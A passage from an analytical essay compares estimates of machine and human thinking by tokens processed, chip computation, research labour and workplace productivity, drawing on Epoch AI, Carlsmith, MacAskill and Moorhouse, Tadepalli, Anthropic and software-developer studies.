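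By Thompson's rules, machines probably did pass human speech and writing at about the time he said they would. But this depends on two weak numbers, China's June figure and the output share. With China's March figure of 140 trillion instead, China and Google together generated only 62 trillion tokens a day. With the June figure and an output share of 10%, they generated 61 trillion. In either case, the other companies would have had to generate well over 100 trillion a day for machines to match humans.

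Thompson offers very little support for the figure that a quarter of tokens are output. He says a ratio of three tokens read to one written is typical of chat, but elsewhere he cites estimates that chat is about 95% output. He also tries to check the ratio against company figures. Google reported processing 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month in October 2025, and he converts Altman's 10 trillion a day to about 300 trillion a month, which is 23% of Google's total. But the 300 trillion is for OpenAI, or for Altman's imaginary company, so dividing it by Google's total doesn't show how much of Google's traffic is output.

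His forecast for a single laboratory looks too early, at least for Google. Google generated 27 trillion tokens a day in May 2026. At the previous year's growth rate, it would reach about 95 trillion a day in January 2027, a little over half of what people say and write. ByteDance, the Chinese company that Thompson ranks as the largest producer at the end of 2025, would need to grow elevenfold in a year to meet the forecast. China's reported jump from 100 trillion to 500 trillion in six months makes that conceivable, if the jump is real.

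### Reading the same page fifty times

The output share is probably falling, because of the way agents work. A language model keeps no memory of its own between steps, so an agent's software usually sends it the whole record so far at every step of a task: the instructions, the documents, the model's earlier answers and the results of any tools it has used. TechNode's report on the Chinese total gives this repeated reading as one reason for the growing demand for computing.

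Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and computer code and takes 50 steps. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets back 1,500 tokens of results, so its input grows by 2,000 tokens a step. It reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 108,000 at the last. Over the whole task it reads 2.95 million tokens and writes 25,000, so output is less than 1% of the tokens processed.

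The agent has read and written only 110,000 tokens, counting each token once. The processed total is 27 times that because it includes the opening instructions fifty times. Providers often store the intermediate results for text that a model has already processed, so processing it again takes much less computation than the first time, but the total can still include the repeated tokens in full.

If all the traffic in China and at Google looked like this, only about 5 trillion of the 607 trillion tokens they process a day would be generated. Some traffic has the opposite pattern, as when a chatbot writes an essay from a one-line request and generates far more tokens than it reads. But as agents account for more of the traffic, assuming that a fixed 25% of processed tokens are generated will increasingly overstate machine output.

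People reread too. A lawyer may go through the same contract five times, and we would normally call all five readings thinking, so it isn't obvious that rereading should count for nothing. But it would be unfair to count it for machines and not for people, as someone does when they compare Google's processed tokens with the words people speak. People also hear what others say, and they take in many more words from books, screens and radios. If people read and heard three words for every one they produced, they would process about 700 trillion tokens a day in total. Google and China together would then be at 86% of the human total, the same share as when we count only output on both sides.

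### The same machines against different totals

The table below divides each machine total by each human total, using Thompson's quarter. A value above 1 means the machine total is larger.

| Human total (tokens a day) | Google, generated (27 trillion) | Google, processed (107 trillion) | Google and China, generated (152 trillion) | Google and China, processed (607 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
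| Knowledge workers' thinking (52 trillion) | 0.5 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 11.7 |
| Everyone's speech and writing (176 trillion) | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Everyone's waking thought (1,300 trillion) | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.5 |

Google's total alone is either half or twice the knowledge workers' total, depending on whether reading counts. Across the table, the machine share of thinking ranges from 2% to 92%. On the machine side, the columns differ only in which companies and which tokens are counted.

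None of the entries comes near the ratio of 999 that Buhler's 99.9% requires. The tokens generated by Google and China would have to grow about 1,160-fold to reach that ratio against human speech and writing. At Google's growth rate in the year to May 2026, that would take under four years. Reaching it against all waking thought, a total seven times as large, would take under five. At that rate, the choice of human total changes the date by only about a year, even though it completely changes the conclusion about today.

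This favours the forecasters, because a large disagreement about what to count becomes a small one about when the forecast will come true. But the growth has to continue, and Google's slowed from nearly 50-fold one year to under 7-fold the next. A thousandfold increase in tokens also takes a thousand times the chips and electricity, unless each token comes to need much less of both. And the forecast would be easier to fulfil than it sounds, because a good part of the growth so far has come from models using more tokens for the same job.

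### More tokens for the same answer

Thompson attributes much of the increase to such changes. Reasoning models, which write out long private reasoning before they answer, use 10 to 40 times as many tokens per question as ordinary ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used 17 times as many per request as the model before it. The longer reasoning often produces a better answer. But a user who asked one question in 2024 and another in 2026 may, without noticing, have used 17 times as many tokens the second time, which would count as a seventeenfold increase in machine "thinking".

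Companies have also given their staff reasons to use more tokens. Axios' *Sam Altman dishes on OpenAI's top token user* describes a culture of "tokenmaxxing", in which employers rank employees by how many tokens they use, as on Amazon's leaderboard. Axios also mentions a finance chief who accidentally oversaw a $500 million computing bill in a single month, which would count as more machine thinking if thinking were measured by volume.

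Altman said on a livestream about businesses' use of OpenAI's products that the heaviest user inside OpenAI goes through about 100 billion tokens a month, and that someone elsewhere uses even more. Six years earlier, the top user had used about 100,000 a month. At Thompson's rate for speech and writing, about 157,000 people together produce 100 billion tokens a month. Even if only a quarter of the employee's tokens were output, that is as much as about 39,000 people produce. It is hard to believe that the employee's results were worth anything like those of 39,000 colleagues.

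The counts for single users aren't consistent either. Thompson lists an OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, six times Altman's figure for the company's heaviest user. The two figures may come from different months or measure different things.

Google's internal use shows a less extreme version of the same gap between tokens and results. Its software developers were processing half a trillion tokens a day in March 2026 and more than three trillion in May. Pichai said the tools dramatically accelerated their work, and later gave the example of a Chrome team that expects to finish a two-year job in three months. That would be an eightfold gain, but on a single project that he chose. He didn't say that Google's developers as a whole got six times as much done in May as in March.

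Waste may shrink now that companies are seeing the bills. According to Pichai, many had used up their 2026 token budgets by May, and he recommended that they move 80% of their work from other leading models to a cheaper Google one. Another weakness of the measure is that a token from a small, cheap model counts the same as one from the best model in the world. The count would stay the same if the cheaper model did the job worse, and would rise if it made mistakes and had to start again.

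Pichai called tokens a "great proxy" for the adoption of AI, and they probably are, at least within one company over a year or two. They measure thinking about as well as the number of pages a student hands in does. A student who writes nothing has probably not done the assignment, but beyond that the page count soon stops being informative.

Much of what people say each day is also of little use, such as greetings, repetition, and minor household questions. There is no reason to expect the useful fraction to be the same for human words and machine tokens.

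The count also leaves out machine work that involves no language. The payroll and route-finding programs that Buhler lists as cognitive work have run for decades without producing tokens, and an aircraft's autopilot produces none either. By the volume measure, machines did almost no thinking before language models came into wide use. Thompson's total also leaves out most of the models that run on people's own phones.

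### Ten bits a second

The largest gap in the count of human thinking is thought that never becomes words. A footballer judging a pass, a cook tasting a sauce and a surgeon feeling for an artery are all thinking, but Gilmore's figure of 10,000 tokens an hour is only an assumption about how much they think.

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people think and act at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing one option from N equally likely ones takes log₂(N) bits, so a person who makes such a choice in T seconds works at log₂(N)/T bits a second.

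A fast typist manages 120 words a minute, or about ten keystrokes a second. English text is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded, which involves no words, gives a similar rate. The solver studies the cube, then puts on the blindfold and turns the faces from memory. A cube has about 43 quintillion arrangements, so identifying one takes about 65 bits. One of the fastest solvers studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, which works out to 12 bits a second. Zheng and Meister find rates of the same order in speech, video games and memory contests. They compare these rates with that of the senses, which take in something like a billion bits a second, nearly all of which never affects what a person does.

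A token is about four characters of English, or about four bits by the same estimate. Ten bits a second is therefore 2.5 tokens a second, or 9,000 an hour, which is close to Gilmore's 10,000. At that rate, humanity's waking thought comes to about 1,200 trillion tokens a day, which hardly changes the bottom row of the table.

The agreement between the two figures is limited evidence, because both partly measure how fast people can produce words. Zheng and Meister included typing and speech in their measurements, and 10,000 tokens an hour is roughly the speed of speech. The cube result is better evidence, because it suggests that the limit isn't how fast people can move their fingers or tongues.

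One objection is that the method counts only the choices the experimenter cares about. While the typist picks letters, her brain is also keeping her upright, timing dozens of muscles and correcting each finger as it moves. All of that takes information, and the calculation leaves most of it out. Zheng and Meister can reply that they are measuring deliberate behaviour, and that nobody would call balancing on a chair thinking. But the boundary is much less clear for the footballer and the surgeon, whose skill lies partly in movements they couldn't describe. Moving that boundary changes the human total, possibly by a great deal.

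The more serious problem is that output speed is a poor measure of the work behind an answer. A chess player who thinks for 20 minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves has produced five bits, or about 0.004 bits a second. By this measure, she thinks about 2,500 times more slowly than a typist copying text. If we count only the answer, a mathematician produces one bit in the three years she spends finding out whether a conjecture is true.

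The same problem arises with machines. A model that writes 50,000 tokens of private reasoning before it answers yes or no also delivers at most one bit, yet its reasoning counts as five thought-hours when measured by volume. If a better model reaches the same answer in 500 tokens, its reasoning counts as three minutes.

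## Comparing computing power with brains

The computation measure compares the arithmetic that the world's chips can do with the arithmetic it would take to replace the world's brains. Analysts know the figure for chips to within a factor of about two, but estimates for brains differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

### How many operations a brain is worth

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot-vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer would need to run a billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so if its tissue does about as much computation per cubic centimetre as the retina, matching the whole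 brain would take 10^14 instructions a second.

Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. A good gaming graphics card now comes close, so his hardware forecast was about right, but nobody knows how to use that hardware to make a machine see, walk and talk like a person.

Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy:

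- The mechanistic method counts what neurons do. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, and an average neuron fires somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. That makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second. Allowing 1 to 100 operations to reproduce the effect of each signal gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.
- The functional method is Moravec's. It takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do and scales up.
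- The limit method derives a ceiling from physics. Erasing one bit of information always costs a minimum amount of energy, and the brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second.
- The communication method compares the flow of information between neurons with the flow between the parts of a computer. Carlsmith got no firm figure from it.

Joe Carlsmith concluded that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s was more likely than not enough to do what a brain does, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

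Thequalifier "given the right software" matters because the figure is a guess at how much hardware would be enough for a program nobody has written. A machine may use more or less computing power for a particular task. By the central figure, a person's brain performs about 10^17 operations in the two minutes it takes to multiply two long numbers on paper, while a computer needs only a few. A language model with 100 billion parameters performs about 200 billion operations per token, so it can write at the speed of speech using less than a thousandth of 10^15 FLOP/s. But no existing program can look after a toddler for an afternoon using 10^15 FLOP/s of hardware.

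So the volume and computation measures can give very different results for the same chip. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP/s counts as one person by computation. If it ran that language model at full speed, it would generate about 5,000 tokens a second and count as about 1,800 people by volume.

### Counting the chips

Martin Hilbert and Priscila López made the first careful count of the world's computing capacity in *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information* (2011). They found that all general-purpose computers together could perform 6.4 × 10^18 instructions a second in 2007, and that this capacity had been growing by 58% a year. They estimated that the neurons in a single brain fire at most about 10^17 times a second, and judged the two numbers roughly comparable. Using Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, the world's computers in 2007 had the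 computing power of 6,400 brains.

The research institute Epoch AI tracks the specialised chips that run AI, using company accounts, disclosures and analysts' reports. Its *AI Chip Sales* measures them in H100-equivalents. A chip's value in this unit is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates that count to 8 January 2026.

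Epoch AI estimates that this capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate is based on quarterly sales, and cumulative sales grew at the same rate, from about 5.0 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2024 to 16.5 million a year later. But growth may be slowing. In each of the first three quarters of 2025, sales were only 2.7 to 2.9 times their level a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in total capacity will slow to match.

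A more recent estimate by Epoch AI is that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips and that this number doubles roughly every nine months. The estimate appeared in a July 2026 New York Times article quoted in *Weekly*, a newsletter about the chip industry. At that rate, the number of chips grows about 2.5-fold a year. This fits reasonably well with 3.3-fold growth in computing power, since newer chips are also faster.

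### When chips match brains

Converting to FLOP/s is easy enough. *Compute & Hardware*, an online reference page, equates 4 million H100s with 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^15 each. By Carlsmith's central figure, then, one H100 is one brain, and in January 2026 the world had about 15 million of them, against some 8 billion human ones. The time until the totals match is:

years = ln(people × brain FLOP/s ÷ installed FLOP/s) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

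If 8 billion human brains each perform 10^15 FLOP/s, their total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP/s, about 533 times the installed computing power of 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP/s. If installed computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, it would match that total in ln(533) ÷ ln(3.3), or 5.3 years from January 2026.

The table repeats the calculation for the low and high brain figures, and for slower growth of 2.25-fold a year. That rate comes from AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, which runs only to the end of 2027 and assumes that each year chips improve 1.35-fold and production grows 1.65-fold.

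| FLOP/s per brain | People matched in January 2026 | Crossover at 3.3-fold growth | Crossover at 2.25-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 1.5 billion | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 10^15 | 15 million | spring 2031 | autumn 2033 |
| 10^17 | 150,000 | early 2035 | mid-2039 |

Changing the brain figure by a factor of 10,000 moves the crossover by about eight years at the faster growth rate and eleven at the slower one. Other uncertainties matter less. Nvidia lists the H100's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as about 2 × 10^15 operations per second, and using that figure would bring the crossover forward by seven months. Real programs rarely reach the peak, and if chips average a third of it, the crossover comes eleven months later. Some of the chips Epoch AI counts are also not yet in a data centre. Reaching Buhler's 99.9% would take 5.8 years after the crossover if computing power grows 3.3-fold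 a year.

All of these dates assume that growth continues, which is hard to believe for the middle and bottom rows. The 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre uses roughly twice as much power as its chips, so the total would be about 20 gigawatts. Chips are getting more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's power use rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing power rose about 17-fold. That works out to about a third more computing per watt each year.

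If efficiency keeps improving at that rate, matching all human brains by spring 2031 would take about 2,300 gigawatts, or two-thirds of all the electricity the world now generates. Under the high estimate of the brain's computing power, matching them in 2035 would take more than 20 times the world's electricity. Under the low estimate, matching them in 2027 would take only about 70 gigawatts, a very large but imaginable increase. All 8 billion human brains together use only about 160 gigawatts.

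### A billion times all human intelligence

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil forecast that the machine intelligence created in 2045 would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence at the time he was writing. He assumed that each brain performs 10^16 calculations a second and rounded the population up to 10 billion, which makes 10^26 calculations a second for humanity. He expected that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy that much computing power and the world would spend about $1 trillion a year on computing. Since $1 trillion is a billion times $1,000, a year's spending would buy a billion times the computing power of all human brains.

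Kurzweil's total is 10^35 calculations a second. Reaching it from 1.5 × 10^22 in twenty years would require computing power to grow about 4.4-fold a year. At 3.3-fold a year, it would reach that total in 2050, about five years late. However, Kurzweil expected nearly all the growth to come from falling prices, whereas most of the recent growth has come from buying more chips.

According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's B300 costs about $43,000 and has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so $1,000 buys around 6 × 10^13 FLOP/s. For $1,000 to buy 10^26 FLOP/s by the end of 2045, the computing power a dollar buys would have to grow about fourfold every year, but it has recently grown by a factor of roughly 1.35 a year.

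Energy is also a problem. Even if each calculation used only the minimum energy physically required to erase one bit at room temperature, 10^35 calculations a second would take about 15 times the world's total energy supply. Kurzweil hoped to solve this with reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, but nobody has built a practical reversible computer.

### Growing 600 times faster

Unlike the computation measure, the labour measure also counts improvements in software. Applying it to research in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the number of AI systems the world can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold a year. It grows 10-fold because better models need less computing for the same work, and a further 2.5-fold because there is more hardware to run them on. They rounded the hardware figure up from 2.3-fold, Epoch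 AI's estimate of yearly growth in Nvidia's chips since 2019.

If AI systems can do research as well as people, AI research effort would also grow 25-fold a year. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. A 25-fold increase is growth of 2,400%, which is at least 600 times the human rate. Elsewhere, the paper says that AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times faster than human cognitive labour.

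This compares growth rates, not amounts. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are about ten million working researchers. Suppose AI systems do the work of 1,000. If AI grew 25-fold in a year, it would add the equivalent of 24,000 researchers, while 4% growth in human researchers would add 400,000. The human lead would grow even though AI's growth rate would be 600 times as high.

But AI would overtake humans in the third year, or in the sixth even if it started with the work of a single researcher. As with tokens, the starting level hardly matters if growth is fast enough, which is the best reason to take the argument seriously.

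The number 600 also depends partly on measuring growth over one year. Over two years, on the same trends, AI research effort would grow 625-fold and the number of human researchers would grow 8.2%, making the ratio about 7,600. Comparing doubling times avoids this problem. AI research effort would double every 2.6 months and the number of human researchers every 17.7 years, so AI research effort would double about 82 times as often.

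MacAskill and Moorhouse write that total research effort would grow far faster than before even if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. If that means AI research effort would grow by 24% a year instead of 2,400%, they are right once AI does a large share of the work. If it means that each doubling would take 100 times as long, AI research effort would grow by only 3.3% a year, more slowly than human research effort.

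### How fast models get cheaper to run

The 10-fold efficiency gain is the least reliable input. MacAskill and Moorhouse derive it mainly from prices, which fell 500-fold in less than three years, from $20 per million tokens for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about $0.04 for a faster model that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits. Cheaper chips are one reason the world has more hardware, so multiplying the price trend by hardware growth counts some of the same progress twice.

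They also offer a theoretical argument. The computing used for training, adjusted for better methods, is growing at least 10-fold a year, and they say that each doubling roughly halves the cost of running a model at a given level of ability. But they calculate in a footnote that halving a language model's running cost takes four times as much training computing. By that rule, a 10-fold increase in training computing makes models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run.

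Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arrives at the same number from data. His preferred estimate tracks how much less computing is needed each year to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, excluding gains from better hardware. It implies an efficiency gain of about 3.2-fold a year. Because this estimate relies on few models over a short period, he pools it with three estimates based on training, which lowers it to about 2.5-fold, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5.

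Price data suggest a much higher figure. Epoch AI reports that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. The steepest falls are probably a poor guide to research ability, because a small model can match an older one's score on a single test without being as useful in general.

The next table combines these estimates with the newer hardware trend of 3.3-fold a year.

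| Efficiency gain per year | Growth in AI labour per year | Ratio to 4% human growth | AI labour doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (Tadepalli, low) | 5-fold | 100 | 5.2 months |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli, pooled) | 8-fold | 180 | 3.9 months |
| 3.2-fold (Tadepalli, preferred) | 11-fold | 240 | 3.5 months |
| 7.5-fold (Tadepalli, high) | 25-fold | 600 | 2.6 months |
| 9-fold (Epoch AI, slowest price fall) | 30-fold | 720 | 2.5 months |
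| 900-fold (Epoch AI, fastest price fall) | about 3,000-fold | 74,000 | 1 month |

MacAskill and Moorhouse's ratio of 600 now requires an estimate at the top of Tadepalli's range, even though hardware has grown faster than they assumed. A ratio of about 200 looks more likely. Even at a ratio of 100, AI labour would double in less than six months.

### Whether more copies mean more research

Multiplying the number of AI systems assumes that many of them can replace a few better ones. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research, because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better work than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

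MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that ability matters, but argue that accounting for it would raise their estimate, because developers can use better methods to build smarter models instead of just running more of the old ones. They cite a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", tens of thousands of people who voted on moves suggested by four strong players. The example supports their argument if AI systems become as good at research as Kasparov was at chess, and otherwise supports Tadepalli's.

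Like Cunningham and colleagues, he asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people, and he distinguishes capability from efficiency. Greater capability lets AI do more of the tasks in AI research, while greater efficiency gets more work out of each chip on the tasks AI can already do. Both have to improve fast enough for progress to keep accelerating, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people become weak links, and if only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

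Tadepalli tests the efficiency condition by dividing the annual logarithmic growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86). The result is 1.07, and the condition is met if it is above 1. At this ratio, doubling the total research effort so far would make AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just over the 2 needed to keep the process going.

He measures capability by the length of task that AI systems can complete in half of their attempts, where length is the time a skilled person takes. He estimates that each time this length doubles, AI becomes able to do about 60% of the research work that still needed people. The capability figure is 3.45, well above the threshold of 1, but the uncertainty around both figures includes values below 1.

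Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else in the model would. MacAskill and Moorhouse, drawing on other studies, also think there is a roughly even chance that the software loop would accelerate.

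They see plenty of room for software to improve. They cite an estimate that a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations, which a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would perform in about 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, or 500 such lifetimes. This comparison is uncertain because the brain figure is. If a brain runs at 10^17 FLOP/s, training Grok 4 took the equivalent of only five lifetimes.

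Research also needs laboratories, equipment and time, and adding AI systems doesn't make a drug trial run faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics, computer science and simulation could still advance quickly, and that with so much AI thinking available, researchers could plan each experiment far more carefully. In their model, fitting a century of technological progress into a decade requires research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for physical bottlenecks, but they don't derive that margin from any data.

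The current web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that returns to scaling up the main stage of training seem to be diminishing faster than before. Developers now get more of their gains from training models to reason, but those gains will also have to slow once growth in computing supply slows.

### Chips, power and money

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's moderate scenario, the hardware for running AI grows 10,000-fold in a decade. If half of the chips installed in early 2025 were running finished models rather than training new ones, and computing per watt keeps improving by a third a year, that hardware would need about as much electricity as the world generates today. Their conservative scenario has 1,000-fold growth, which would need a tenth as much electricity.

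Money may run out sooner. Epoch AI reports that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, and argues that speeding up chip production would take dramatic economic changes. Even keeping up the 3.3-fold annual trend would require spending to grow about 2.4-fold a year, if a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing each year. At that rate, spending would exceed the size of today's world economy in five to six years. The leading laboratories' computing power can grow faster than the total for a while if they use a larger share of the chips. But five of them already used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly two-fifths of the 15 million total, so a larger share can't multiply their computing power by much more than 2.5.

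If hardware stopped growing on the day AI research effort matched human research effort, ten years of efficiency gains would multiply AI research effort about 67-fold at the bottom of Tadepalli's range, 10,000-fold at his pooled estimate and 120,000-fold at his preferred one. A 67-fold increase is far too small to produce a century of progress in a decade. A 10,000-fold increase just meets MacAskill and Moorhouse's cautious requirement.

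But recent efficiency gains came while, each year, laboratory staff grew about 2.4-fold and the computing used in the largest training runs grew about 5-fold. If the amount of hardware stayed fixed, AI systems would have to make up for both, and they can't replace experiments that need more chips.

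## What workplaces and national statistics show so far

AI already writes most of the code at some companies that build it. If machine thinking is replacing human work, or earning what human thinking earns, the change should appear in these workplaces before it appears in national statistics. Data from both can be used to roughly test the labour and value measures.

### How much code machines write

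Google said in April 2026 that AI writes 75% of its new code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's language model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

The three figures all come from companies that sell AI, and they have different definitions. Google's is a share of new code. Anthropic's 80% is a share of the lines added to its production code, which leaves out scripts and experiments. Its executives claim 90% or more when those are included. Anthropic calls the 80% conservative because its records miss some of Claude's lines and because the remainder includes code that ordinary software generated. The 26% covers research that Claude drives under human supervision,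 and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, press articles reported him saying that this was now true at Anthropic. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, disputes that claim.

AI can write a large share of the code without replacing the same share of human work. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, Claude's part alone was 6.4 times a typical engineer's output in 2024, so at least five-sixths of Claude's code was in addition to what engineers were producing before.

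The labour measure is hard to apply to work that wouldn't have been done without AI. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years. The labour measure would count that as four years of work. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have happened, so the company had presumably never thought the fixes worth four years of an engineer's salary.

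Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March 2026 it polled 130 of its research staff, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its newest model as without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, citing METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's trial in early 2025, experienced developers were 19% slower with AI. The tools have improved a great deal since, but people may be no better at judging their own speed.

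Anthropic also tested whether Claude can choose the next step in a research project. It collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

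### What a 12-hour task means

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is how long a skilled person would take to do the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Anthropic cites horizons of about four minutes for a Claude model released in March 2024, an hour and a half for one released a year later, and 12 hours for one released a year after that. Anthropic says the horizon now doubles about every four months, whereas it used to double every seven.

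METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, from spring 2026, could do tasks of at least 16 hours. METR warned that this was near the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, so the result can't show whether the trend was continuing, speeding up or slowing down.

A model with a 12-hour time horizon may save a person far less than 12 hours, because someone has to check its work and do the whole task by hand if it failed. Suppose the model succeeds half the time on a 12-hour task and checking takes two hours. The task then takes the person an average of 2 + 0.5 × 12 = 8 hours, which saves a third of the time. If checking takes seven hours, the average is 13 hours, which is longer than doing the task without the model. The time horizon leaves out checking time, which turns out to be one of the main limits on savings in practice.

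### A company that doubled its pull requests

The most detailed evidence from an ordinary workplace comes from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers a target of doubling the number of pull requests they merged within twelve months by using AI. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before they are added to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

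The company reached its target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. But this increase also reflects everything else that changed at the company. Developers had started using AI in different months, so to isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started, then subtracted the change among developers whose AI use had stayed the same.

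He and colleagues' preferred estimate is that AI had raised developers' output by 46% by April 2026. Output rose about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came gradually as they used it more. The size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools. Two other statistical methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% and 18%, and the 18% estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

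The increase in merged pull requests doesn't seem to come from developers splitting the same work into smaller pieces, as they might under pressure to merge more. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes grew faster than pull requests as a whole. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. These checks don't measure what the extra code achieved.

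Human review did not keep up, as the number of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers rose by half. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share checked by automated reviewers rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but that measure would miss slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair. Anthropic reports that human review has become a bottleneck at the company too.

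He and his colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the industry because this company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI use raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12%, too small to distinguish from chance. Banks, hospitals and governments run a lot of old software, so they may gain less.

The company also shows how far the measures can diverge in a single office:

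- By April 2026, about 90% of its pull requests carried a label marking them as written by AI.
- If the same pull requests would have taken 1.46 times as much human work without AI, machines did 0.46/1.46, or 32%, of the work by the labour measure.
- The company was spending $856 a month per developer on its main AI tool, or about $10,000 a year. If a developer costs it $150,000 a year, which is a guess, the machines' share by the value measure was about 6%.

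Spending on that tool was only $42 a month per developer in July 2025. By April 2026 it had risen twentyfold, while pull requests per developer had risen 1.7-fold, so AI spending per pull request rose about twelvefold.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a step towards usable software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the gain remains after each later step. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the website where much of the world's software is written, using GitHub's public records and private usage data from its owner, Microsoft. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

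They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools. The first completes code as a developer types, the second writes code alongside the developer, and the third works alone on an assigned task. A commit (third row below) is a single saved set of changes.

| Output per developer | Multiple after adopting all three tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
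| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Developers wrote 17 times as much code but released 30% more software. Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with the weak-link argument, in which the human work of reviewing and releasing code limits the gains from having machines write it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort in the next. At that elasticity, if writing code made up half the cost of a release, even unlimited free code would increase releases by only 26%.

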